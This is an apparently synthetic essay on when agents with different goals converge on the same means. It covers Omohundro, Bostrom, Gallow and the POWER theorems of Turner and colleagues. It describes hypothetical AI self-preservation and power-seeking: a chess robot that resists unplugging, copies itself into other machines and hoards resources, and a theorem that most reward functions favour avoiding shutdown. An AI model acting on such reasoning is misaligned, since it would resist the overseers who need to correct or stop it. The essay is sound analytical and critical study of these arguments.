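# When Different Goals Lead to the Same Means: Environmental Conditions for Instrumental Convergence and Divergence

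## What does it mean for means to converge or diverge?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to choose the same means. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For example, a person who wants to sail around the world and a person who wants to endow a professorship both have a reason to save money. Instrumental divergence is the opposite pattern, in which agents with different final goals choose different means, and an observer who does not know an agent's goal can do little better than guess what it will choose.

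The topic comes up mostly in arguments about advanced AI, where it bears on whether a machine's behavior can be predicted. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If this is right, we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence alone. Bostrom thought prediction might still be possible if designers gave the machine a goal they chose, or if it was a copy of a human mind and inherited human motives. Failing both, some means may be so widely useful that an intelligent machine will adopt them whatever its final goal.

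### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

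Omohundro's standard illustration is a robot that plays chess. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the robot resists anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't play chess without power. It breaks into other machines to copy itself. It also tries to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, since more of these would help with "almost all goals".

Omohundro generalises over goals and designs, telling his audience that he did not care what the goal was or whether the system consisted of neural nets or theorem provers. But his story about a chess-playing robot takes for granted an environment in which there is a plug to guard, other machines can be broken into, and extra matter lets the robot play more chess.

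Bostrom defined an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it would raise the agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. In his 2014 book, which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*, "many intelligent agents" became "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". Both versions therefore generalise over what agents want and over the situations they are in, and a defender has to support both generalisations.

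Bostrom's list of convergent values resembles Omohundro's: self-preservation, preservation of final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. But Bostrom says more often that an item's usefulness depends on the situation. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need for intelligence of its own. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. An agent without an easy way to gather resources, or to turn them into anything useful, may do better to leave them alone. Bostrom's strongest predictions concern a special case, a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious rivals.

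Bostrom gives examples of what he means by "a wide range of situations" but no way to measure how wide the range is, and it is hard to see what the measure would be. Gallow says that he knows a very natural way to spread probabilities over the goals an agent might have, but no natural way to spread them over the decisions it might face. So we can't test the thesis by sampling environments at random and counting how many produce convergence. We have to take particular kinds of environment and work out why agents' means converge or diverge in them.

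### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Gallow also finds two different claims inside Bostrom's definition. The value claim is that it would probably be useful for an agent with unknown goals to *have* power, technology, resources and so on. The pursuit claim is that it will probably be rational for such an agent to *seek* them. Bostrom presents the value claim as "implying" the pursuit claim, but Gallow denies this. He observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take to get it, and he might well fail.

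Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement of Omohundro's argument on his website, takes the same step. It argues that most goals require resources and that more resources usually make better outcomes possible, so a rational system "will therefore develop" subgoals related to resources. This inference leaves out what it takes to acquire the resources and what else the system could have done.

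Sympathisers of the thesis recognise this gap too. The entry *Instrumental convergence* on the wiki Arbital illustrates it with a plane ticket. If you want to be in San Francisco, paying $20,000 for a ticket there serves you better than doing nothing, but you still should not do it if someone else sells the ticket for $400. To show that a strategy is convergent, one must show that for most goals no alternative does better. Arbital's contributors think that a very general strategy such as "acquire resources" has a fair chance of being convergent, because the only alternative is not to acquire them. A narrow strategy such as "mine resources with pickaxes" has many alternatives, and one of them will probably do better.

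Gallow reports a common reply that a superintelligence would be much more willing than a human to pursue resources and technology, because getting them would cost it much less. He answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's goals, which believers in the orthogonality thesis are not entitled to do a priori. This seems only half right. How bad it is to spend a year on something does depend on the goal. But whether it takes a year, and which outcomes become unreachable in the meantime, depends on the environment, and one can know a good deal about the environment without knowing the goal. Bostrom's own argument that resources would be cheap relies on facts about the environment. Once an agent can build a space probe that copies itself, a single successful launch is enough to start all the expansion that follows.

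Any argument about how AI systems will behave depends on the pursuit claim. Examining that claim requires an account of when an act is rational for an agent and a way to represent uncertainty about what the agent wants.

### Expected utility and random goals

Bostrom's definition is based on raising the chances that an agent achieves its goal, which suits goals that are either achieved or not. But many goals can be achieved to different degrees, and an act can make a modest success more likely while ruling out a great one. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

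Most of the formal work on convergence uses the standard account from decision theory. An outcome is a way things can end up. A goal assigns each outcome a number, its utility, which is higher for outcomes that satisfy the agent better. The expected utility of an act is the average of these utilities, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. A rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility.

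Suppose an agent values outcome A at 0.7, B at 0.9 and C at 0.2. It can have A for certain, or it can take a gamble that yields B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. The gamble is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the agent chooses A even though it values B most. If the probability of B rises to 0.8 and that of C falls to 0.2, the gamble is worth 0.76, so the agent takes it. The agent's choice changes with the environment even though its goal stays the same.

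Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI systems would choose in this way. Omohundro argued that competition and self-improvement push agents towards it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy, and others can exploit him. Bostrom replied to such arguments that an agent who does not expect to meet clever exploiters loses little by being somewhat incoherent. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is also sceptical of such arguments but still assumes that agents maximise expected utility. He points out that this assumption concerns how agents reason from ends to means and leaves the ends completely open.

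Random goals, drawn from a probability distribution that favours no outcome over another, represent ignorance of an agent's ends. Tarsney requires that any assignment of utilities to outcomes be exactly as likely as the same utilities assigned in a different order. Gallow requires that all outcomes have the same average utility, and that learning how much the agent values one outcome reveal nothing about how much it values the rest. Neither claims that engineers will produce goals at random. Tarsney uses the assumption as a formal stand-in for knowing nothing about the goal. Gallow grants it for the sake of argument, but thinks it a fair worry that a system trained for a task is more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

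### How often is often enough?

Suppose an agent with random goals is choosing among *n* acts. If nothing distinguished the acts, its goals would favour each with probability 1/*n*, which Gallow takes as his baseline. An act is convergent, in a weak sense, if random goals favour it with probability greater than 1/*n*.

The standard is deliberately low. On a menu of ten acts, an act meets it even if only 15 per cent of agents choose it. Gallow compares this to picking a number between one and a billion. Because people like round numbers, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is very unlikely to pick either.

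Others use a higher threshold. Tarsney's informal gloss requires an agent with random goals to be more likely than not to pursue the thing in question. Arbital's entry uses a threshold of 90 per cent, which it describes as arbitrary, and applies it to a different population, goals that a fairly short computer program can express. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an environment but disagree about whether "most goals converge" there, because one uses a threshold of 1/*n* and the other uses 90 per cent.

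### A junction and four roads

A traveller at a fork illustrates the difference between convergence and divergence. The left road leads to prize A, where the journey ends. The right road leads to a junction, from which the traveller can go on to B, C or D. Travel is free and safe, and the traveller cares only about which prize it ends up with. Its values for the four prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution.

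The traveller goes left only if it values A more than each of B, C and D. Ignoring ties, each of the four prizes is equally likely to be its favourite, so 1 agent in 4 goes left and the other 3 take the road to the junction. There are two acts at the fork, so the baseline is 1/2. The junction's share of 3/4 is above that baseline and is also a majority, but it is below Arbital's 90 per cent, which would require nine prizes beyond the junction instead of three.

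Agents don't value the junction for its own sake. An agent is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, and the same is true of A and C, and of A and D. But it will choose A only if it prefers A to all three, and will go to the junction if it prefers any of them to A. Gallow has a longer version of this map, a game in which a new prize is offered each day and the player must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are thirty prizes, and each player's values for them are independent and identically distributed, 29 players in 30 will wait on the first day.

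Even on a map this small, the figure of 3 in 4 depends on assuming that agents' values for the four outcomes vary alike. Suppose instead that some agents love A and others hate it, while all of them are lukewarm about B, C and D. Then A is nearly always either the best outcome or the worst, and the junction's share drops from three quarters to little more than one half.

If there is no junction and four separate roads run from the starting point, one to each prize, then there are four possible acts and the baseline is 1/4. Exactly 1 agent in 4 takes each road, which matches the baseline, so the means do not converge. Someone who knows the whole map but not the traveller's goal has no reason to bet on one road over another.

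Both maps have the same agents and prizes, and on both a quarter of the agents end up with each prize. The only difference is that on the junction map the routes to B, C and D share their first stretch. At the junction, the agents who took that stretch split evenly among three acts. An observer who could predict the first step with fair confidence would therefore have to guess the next one.

Real environments are more complicated than either map. A means may use up resources or fail, and other agents may get what the agent wants first or block its way. The agent may care about the means as well as the goal, and whoever describes the environment has to decide what counts as one means or one goal. Each of these factors can make a situation more like the junction map or more like the map of four separate roads. Before predicting what agents with unknown goals will do in an environment, we therefore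 need to find out which of its features make it resemble each map.

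## When do most goals favour the action that leaves more options open?

On the junction map, three in four travellers take the road that keeps three prizes within reach. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that an action suits more goals if it leaves more options open, but only for environments with a certain kind of symmetry. The paper also gives a way to count goals without specifying how likely each one is.

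### Rewards, discounting and optimal policies

Turner and colleagues model an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is whatever is on the screen.

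A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. The agent receives that number for each time step it spends in the state. Future rewards count for less, because a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away is worth half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away is worth a quarter as much. An agent with a higher γ is more patient.

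A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value from any state. V*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy from state s.

In these terms, each prize on the junction map is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. An agent that settles at prize A collects R(A) on every step, for a total of R(A)/(1 − γ). An agent that goes to B, C or D also collects the junction's reward on the way. The traveller who cares only about which prize it ends up with corresponds to an agent with γ close to 1, because that agent gets nearly all of its reward from the place where it settles.

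### How POWER measures a state

Turner and colleagues wanted a number for how well placed an agent is to achieve goals in general. Their answer is POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. Suppose we put an agent in state s, draw its reward function from some distribution, and let it act optimally. POWER is the reward per step that we should expect it to get from then on:

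POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E stands for the average over the distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step, because the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. The formula is undefined at γ = 0 and γ = 1, so Turner and colleagues use its limit there.

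Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expected maximum of *n* such numbers is *n*/(*n* + 1). We can now compare the states at the ends of the two roads:

- At prize A, V* is R(A)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(A) and multiplying by the factor leaves R(A), which is 1/2 on average.
- At the junction, the agent collects R(J) once and then settles at the best of B, C and D. The same steps leave the highest of three random numbers, which is 3/4 on average.

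Neither figure depends on γ, but the POWER of the starting fork does. An agent with γ near 0 considers only the next step, so it takes the better of A and the junction, and the fork's POWER is 2/3. An agent with γ near 1 chooses among all four prizes, and the fork's POWER rises to 4/5.

An action seeks POWER, relative to another action, if it leads on average to a state with more POWER. The road to the junction does so, because 3/4 is more than 1/2. But the agent gives up this POWER as soon as it picks a prize. Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* compares this to earning money in order to spend it. The post also shows how POWER depends on patience. In its example, two roommates agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The one who chooses the shop gains POWER when γ is low, and the one who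 chooses the home gains it when γ is high.

An agent takes the road to the junction if (1 − γ)R(J) + γ × max(R(B), R(C), R(D)) > R(A). Since R(A) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any number in that range is that number. The share of agents who go to the junction is therefore the average of the left-hand side, which is 1/2 + γ/4. This is just over half for very impatient agents, 62.5 per cent at γ = 1/2, and three quarters for agents who care only about the long run.

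### What "most" reward functions means

These percentages all depend on a particular distribution of rewards. So did early versions of the theorems, which required the rewards of different states to be independent and identically distributed. Turner and colleagues later dropped this requirement and counted permutations instead.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can make by reshuffling which state gets which of its numbers. Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second.

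Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with a simplified Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Let us start with a goal that is as favourable to death as possible, with 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. Its orbit has six members:

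| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is better in four cases out of six, and any other three different numbers would give the same count.

The argument extends to one outcome against *n*. Suppose the single outcome is strictly best on some reward function. Swapping its value with that of one of the *n* others gives a member of the same orbit on which that other outcome is strictly best. There are *n* such swaps, and no two of them can ever produce the same reward function, because each puts the highest value in a different place. So for every member of the orbit that favours the single outcome, at least *n* members favour the larger set.

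So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the members with a strict preference prefer the larger set, and the share is exactly *n*/(*n* + 1) if all the values are different. For the junction, with three prizes against one, the share is 3/4. With 99 against one, it is 99 per cent. If values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, every permutation is equally likely, so *n*/(*n* + 1) is also the probability that an agent with a random goal prefers the larger set.

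Turner and colleagues had proved only the weaker claim that at least as many goals favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. They asked whether an environment with more symmetries would guarantee a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that it would for a wide class of decision-makers, including some that are not optimal.

We can permute beliefs about goals as well as goals. An observer who is 90 per cent sure that the traveller loves prize A above everything else should bet on the left road, and this is consistent with the theorems. They imply that three of the four possible beliefs of this form, one for each prize, would make the junction the better bet, but counting beliefs can't show whether hers is right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be much more likely to arise than others, and that designers usually try to specify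 a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that does not reward bad kinds of power-seeking. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can learn little about what an agent will do with its own values from what it would do with permuted ones.

### Why the larger set must contain a copy of the smaller

Swapping the values of two final outcomes works in Pac-Man because the simplified game ends as soon as he picks one. In a longer game with discounting, the states visited on the way matter too. Turner and colleagues therefore describe each policy by its visit distribution, which is the discounted time the agent spends in each state when following that policy. On the junction map, an agent that takes the left road spends one step at the start and then stays at A for ever. Under one of the policies that go right, it spends one step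 at the start and one at the junction, then stays at B for ever.

Turner and colleagues' symmetry condition compares the visit distributions available after each of two actions, *a* and *a′*. It holds if swapping some states in pairs turns every visit distribution available after *a′* into one available after *a*, so that the options after *a* include a copy of the options after *a′*. They prove that if this condition holds, and the agent can reach the states beyond either action only by taking that action or an equivalent one now, then most reward functions favour *a* and *a* tends to lead to more POWER, at every discount rate γ. If *a* also allows a visit distribution outside this copy, and that distribution is optimal for some reward function, the reverse claims are false whenever γ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

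The junction map doesn't meet this condition. The agent reaches A in one step but must spend a step at the junction before reaching B, and no relabelling can remove that extra step.

The general claim fails here, even though the junction has more prizes beyond it and the uniform distribution favoured it at every γ above 0. Suppose γ = 1/2 and the rewards of the six states are 0, 52, 77, 89, 95 and 100, in some order. The agent goes left if R(A) is greater than the average of R(J) and the best prize beyond the junction. The rewards bunch together towards the top, so in any three of them the middle one is above the average of the other two. The agent therefore goes left unless A is worse than both the junction and the best prize beyond it. There are 720 ways to assign the six rewards to the six states. A is worse than both in 324 of them, so the agent takes the left road, which has a single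 prize, in the other 396, or 55 per cent of this orbit.

The agent on the right road must use a step at the junction, and with rewards like these, the average of two rewards rarely matches a single high one. Turner's post has a more extreme example. One action leads to a state with no further choices, and another leads to a state with one further choice. The rewards are drawn independently from a distribution in which high values are more common than low ones. At one discount rate, about 91 per cent of reward functions favour the state with no further choices.

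We can repair the junction map by adding a milestone to the left road, so that the agent must also spend a step there before it reaches A. Suppose a reward function favours the left road, and we swap the milestone's value with the junction's and A's value with B's. The right road then offers everything that the left road used to offer, while the left road offers only what the route through the junction to B used to offer, which was worse. The swap therefore pairs each reward function that favours left with its own reward function that favours right. So at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left, however patient or impatient the agent is.

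Turner and colleagues apply the result to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase would strictly reduce the robot's options, which suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. But they describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy. The difficulty is that the routes after one action must match routes after the other step for step, including the timing.

### Patient agents and the off switch

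The condition is much easier to satisfy if the agent is perfectly patient. At γ = 1, Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise their average reward per step over an infinite future. Even a thousand-step detour doesn't change this average, which depends only on the state or cycle of states the agent ends up in.

So for these agents we only need to compare long-run patterns. If the patterns in one set include a relabelled copy of those in another, and the remaining patterns that could be optimal share no states with either set, then for most reward functions the agent does at least as well by ending up in the larger set. The original junction map satisfies this condition without a milestone, because {B, C, D} contains a copy of {A}.

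Shutdown is a natural application. Turner and colleagues represent it as a terminal state, which the agent can't leave. In their main example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't return to its starting point after any of these. Each room has two states beyond its doorway. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one, and must keep leaving and returning to use the other.

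Thorstad gives this agent a goal that favours shutdown. The agent values shutdown at 3, the two inner states of the left-hand room at 2 each, the two inner states of the right-hand room at 1 each, and the starting point and both doorways at 0. There are 1,680 different ways to assign these eight numbers to the eight states. If the agent maximises its average reward, shutdown is strictly the best option in only 321 of them, or about 19 per cent. For example, swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes the agent go right.

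Turner and colleagues prove a general result about states in which an agent could remain for ever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than the original state gives at least as much average reward as staying there. If it can reach two or more others, the reverse claim, that staying is at least as good for most reward functions, is false. The agent may still pass through the state. For example, a robot that could idle in the middle of a room will tend not to stay there for ever, but it may well cross the middle on its way elsewhere. But an agent can't leave shutdown, so if it is to end up elsewhere, it must never shut down.

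The effect can be large. If shutdown is one state, and staying on lets the agent settle in any of a thousand others, then at least 1,000 out of every 1,001 permutations with a strict preference favour staying on. The same pattern appears in Turner's post, in a game of tic-tac-toe against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In one position, five available moves end the game at once and a sixth leads to five further endings. If rewards are random and the agent cares a great deal about the future, the sixth move is optimal for half of all goals and each of the others is optimal for a tenth.

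The shutdown result covers where the agent would prefer to settle, given a model in which staying on is possible. I would not read it as a proof that such an agent would fight its operators. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they note that they have no formal account of when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. The count also depends on the decision to model shutdown as one state and everything else as many.

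An action that strictly seeks POWER when agents are perfectly patient (γ = 1) also does so at discount rates close enough to 1, because POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues leave open whether a corresponding result holds for the share of goals that favour an action.

### Where the theorems do not apply

Some of the limits come from the model. The theorems cover environments with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in. They also require exact copies, which Turner and colleagues note can be hard to find when an environment has irregular randomness. In a review published beneath Turner's post, John Wentworth objects that the model treats the state of the world as a single object without parts, which makes it hard to say what a resource is or which part of the world an agent controls. He would like an explanation of convergence that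 starts from such features. Turner agreed with him.

The options an action opens also depend on what the agent can do. In an example from Turner's post, people want to travel as quickly as possible to a randomly chosen point on Earth. Most of them should begin by driving to the nearest airport. But someone with a private jet that can fly anywhere has no reason to go there, even though the destinations are the same.

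Another assumption is that the agent acts optimally. POWER counts anything that some policy would achieve, even if the agent has no hope of finding that policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy chooses the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment with an astronomical number of actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one final outcome and half to another. In a second state, two of the actions each lead to a different outcome, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal agent can reach three outcomes from the second state and two from the first, so the second has more POWER. But an agent that learned by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two special actions, and would be better off in the first state.

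Turner has since become much more critical of the approach. In a note added in 2023, he describes his post as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in AI training.

Combining several results about "most" goals is also risky. If 60 per cent of an orbit favours one action in one situation, and 60 per cent favours another action in a later situation, the two groups may overlap in as little as 20 per cent of the orbit. Turner and colleagues give a similar warning about comparing the POWER of three states, since the expected rankings of the first pair and the second pair may hold for different distributions.

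### A map on which most goals favour fewer options

Most goals can favour the action that leaves fewer options, even when the environment is finite and the agent is optimal and extremely patient. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second is optimal for twice as many goals. The following map has the same figures.

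A traveller starts at a point with two roads. The north road leads to an inn, where the traveller can stay forever or walk on to a crossroads. The north-east road leads directly to the crossroads. From there, the traveller can go to B or C, where the journey ends. Going north therefore leaves three places to settle (the inn, B and C), while going north-east leaves only B and C. If rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1] and γ is close to 1, POWER is about 3/4 at the inn, the expected maximum of three rewards, and about 2/3 at the crossroads, the expected maximum of two.

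The traveller should go north if it likes the inn better than B and C. If it likes B best, it should go north-east, because going north would get it to B a step later, in effect swapping one step at B for one step at the inn, which it likes less. The same is true if it likes C best. Each of the three places is equally likely to be the favourite, so two travellers in three take the road with fewer options. This doesn't depend on the uniform distribution either. For any reward function with five different values, one for each place on the map, exactly two thirds of its permutations favour the north-east road when γ is close enough to 1.

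Most travellers prefer the road with less POWER because POWER is an average over goals, so it reflects how much each traveller gains as well as how many gain. The travellers who love the inn gain a lot from being able to stay there, which raises the average. The rest lose only one step by going north, but there are twice as many of them. Any traveller who gives the delay even a little weight will mind the detour, but a perfectly patient one who looked only at long-run average reward would not, since one lost step does not change an average over infinitely many steps.

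This map doesn't contradict the theorems, because both roads lead to B and C. The theorem for all discount rates assumes the agent can't reach the places one action leads to by taking the other. The theorem for perfectly patient agents is about where they settle, not which road they take. Turner and colleagues therefore recommend looking for forks where each action leads to final outcomes that the other rules out. They think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

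## When does a goal-specific action beat keeping options open?

On the map with the inn, a one-step delay led two in three travellers to take the road with fewer options. Tolls, delays and risks can have the same effect on other maps. How large they must be depends on how much the extra options are worth to the traveller, and most of them are worth nothing to a traveller that knows its goal and the map.

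### Options are for agents who are unsure

A traveller on the junction map whose favourite prize is B goes right because B lies that way, and it would still go right if C and D vanished. The figure of 3 in 4 reflects only the observer's uncertainty about the traveller's goal.

Suppose we build a path from the junction to A, so that the right-hand road keeps all four prizes within reach, and charge a small toll on that road. A traveller who likes A best could now reach it by going right, but would still go left to avoid the toll, so the new path changes nobody's choice.

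Economists use "option value" for what an unsure agent will pay to keep a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. Fisher (1997) restates the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A landowner can develop a tract of land now, which is irreversible, or preserve it for one period and decide after learning what each use is worth.

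Suppose the land will be worth 100 as farmland for certain, and either 160 or 20 as forest, with equal chances. A landowner who had to settle the matter today would choose farmland, because the forest is worth only 90 on average. A landowner who waits will keep a forest worth 160 and clear one worth 20, for an average of 130. Leaving aside what the land yields in the meantime, the chance to wait is worth 130 − 100 = 30. In general, the option value is

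E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]).

This is never negative, because the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the conditions for quasi-option value. Waiting has no benefit if it can't resolve the uncertainty. In the example, a landowner who already knew that the forest was worth 160 would keep it, and the right to clear it later would add no value.

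That landowner is unsure about the land, while Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who behave as if they were unsure what they will want later. He studies choices among sets of options from which a person will later pick one. For example, someone might prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only one of them. A diner who was sure of wanting fish would be just as happy with the fish restaurant. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the theory to people who sometimes prefer commitment, such as a diner who avoids restaurants with good desserts because he expects to give in.

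Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their utilities will never change, so they have neither of these motives. But an agent that is sure of its goal may still be unsure about the world. Suppose each of the four prizes is equally likely to be gold or silver, and a sign at the junction lists what lies at B, C and D. A traveller who wants gold has a 1/2 chance of finding it at A. Going to the junction raises that chance to 7/8, because the traveller misses out only if all three prizes there are silver. The odds are the same for a traveller who wants silver, so both will go to the junction if the toll is less than 3/8 of what the right metal is worth to them. Without the sign, they would have to choose blindly among B, C and D, with the same 1/2 chance as at A, so both would go to A if there were any toll.

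The sign produces a stronger kind of convergence than the original map because every traveller gains from having the options. On the original map, each traveller gains from only one option, determined by its goal.

An observer who must choose a road for a traveller, and will learn the traveller's tastes only at the junction, is in the same position as the landowner. With uniform values, POWER is 3/4 at the junction and 1/2 at A, so the observer should be willing to give up as much as 1/4 in reward to send the traveller to the junction. We can therefore think of a difference in POWER as what the extra options are worth to someone who doesn't yet know the goal.

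### What a toll does

Suppose travellers who know their goals lose c by taking the road to the junction, where c is on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the prizes. There are n prizes beyond the junction, and M is the highest value a traveller gives to any of them. The traveller goes right when M − c is greater than its value for A.

With uniform values, the chance of this is M − c itself, or zero if M is less than c. The share of travellers who go right is the average of this chance over M. All n values lie below m with probability mⁿ, so the density of M is n·mⁿ⁻¹, and the share is

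∫ (m − c)·n·mⁿ⁻¹ dm, from m = c to m = 1
= n(1 − cⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1) − c(1 − cⁿ)
= n/(n + 1) − c + cⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

The last term is tiny unless the cost is high, so each extra 0.01 of cost lowers the share of travellers who keep their options open by almost one percentage point. With three prizes, the share falls from 75 per cent at no cost to about 50 per cent at c = 0.25. With nine, it is about 65 per cent at that cost. The share stays below 1 − c because a traveller who values A above 1 − c will go left however many prizes lie beyond the junction, so at c = 0.1 no number of prizes can meet Arbital's 90 per cent threshold.

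The junction loses its majority at almost exactly the highest toll the uninformed observer would accept, which is 0.25 for three prizes and 0.4 for nine.

The formula assumes the same cost for every traveller, which is doubtful because how much a cost matters depends on the agent's goal. Variation in the cost makes little difference, however. If the cost is zero for half the travellers and 0.5 for the rest, about 51 per cent go right, compared with 50 per cent when it is 0.25 for everyone. The average cost matters a great deal, and an observer who doesn't know the goals may find it hard to estimate. Gallow imagines an agent that wants to calculate digits of π and could pause to repurpose humanity's atoms. He argues that we shouldn't assume away the possibility that it would rather keep calculating. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even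 if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. For an agent with several goals, the cost of a means to one goal includes the damage it does to the others.

### Delay, risk and deadlines

Suppose the road is free but slow, and the delay multiplies the value of every prize beyond the junction by a factor d between 0 and 1. A traveller goes right if d·M is greater than its value for A. The chance of this is d·M, and M averages n/(n + 1), so the share who go right is

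d·n/(n + 1).

This reaches one half at d = 2/3 with three prizes and at d = 5/9 with nine. If d is below 1/2, a majority will go left no matter how many prizes there are.

With uniform rewards, discounting never made the junction the worse choice for a majority of goals in Turner and colleagues' model, because their agent collects the junction's reward on the way. In the calculation here, the agent earns nothing on the way. Whether delay counts against keeping options open therefore depends partly on what the agent gets while it waits.

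Losses from delay add up when options arrive one after another. In Gallow's game of thirty daily prizes, 29 players in 30 wait on the first day if waiting doesn't reduce the prizes' value. If players know in advance how much they value each prize, these values are uniformly distributed, and each day of waiting takes a tenth off the value of whatever remains, only about 64 per cent wait. If each day takes off a fifth, about 51 per cent do. Adding more prizes at the end hardly raises these shares, because even at a tenth a day, a prize 29 days away has already lost 95 per cent of its value.

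Risk can have the same effect as delay. If the right-hand road carries a probability p of a breakdown that leaves the traveller with nothing of value, its expected value is (1 − p)·M, so 1 − p replaces d. With three prizes, a one-in-three risk reduces the share to half.

This calculation assumes that a breakdown is the worst possible outcome. If its value is random, like that of the other outcomes, the share is 3/4 − p/4, which stays above half unless a breakdown is certain. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal can't assume that the agent dreads a breakdown as most people would.

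Deadlines are harsher than a gradual loss of value from delay, because a prize that arrives too late is worth nothing. If a third of travellers have deadlines that rule out the second stretch of road, and 3/4 of the rest go right, then only half of all travellers go right.

Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no need to enhance its own cognition, develop advanced technology, hoard resources or repurpose your atoms, and doing any of these would be irrational because it would keep you waiting longer. He rightly leaves survival off this list, since a robot switched off on the way to the store will deliver no milk. A detour can also be worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes. Spending five minutes fetching a bicycle that doubles the robot's speed would save five minutes on a twenty-minute walk but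 lose a minute on an eight-minute one.

### Goals that are soon met

The milk agent also has a goal that it can meet completely. Suppose travellers regard each prize as either good enough or useless, and each prize is good enough with probability 0.9. If the road to the junction is free, most travellers can get what they want on either side and don't care which way they go. If these travellers toss a coin, about 55 per cent of all travellers will go right. Even the smallest toll will send the indifferent ones left, so only 10 per cent will go right, almost all of them travellers for whom A is useless. More prizes can't raise the share above 10 per cent, because a traveller who is content with A has no use for a better prize.

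With uniform values, a tiny toll makes only a tiny difference, so convergence is much more fragile among agents whose goals are easy to meet. Similarly, Tarsney expects even near-absolute power to tempt most agents, except when their prospects are already very good without it or when seeking it has serious downsides.

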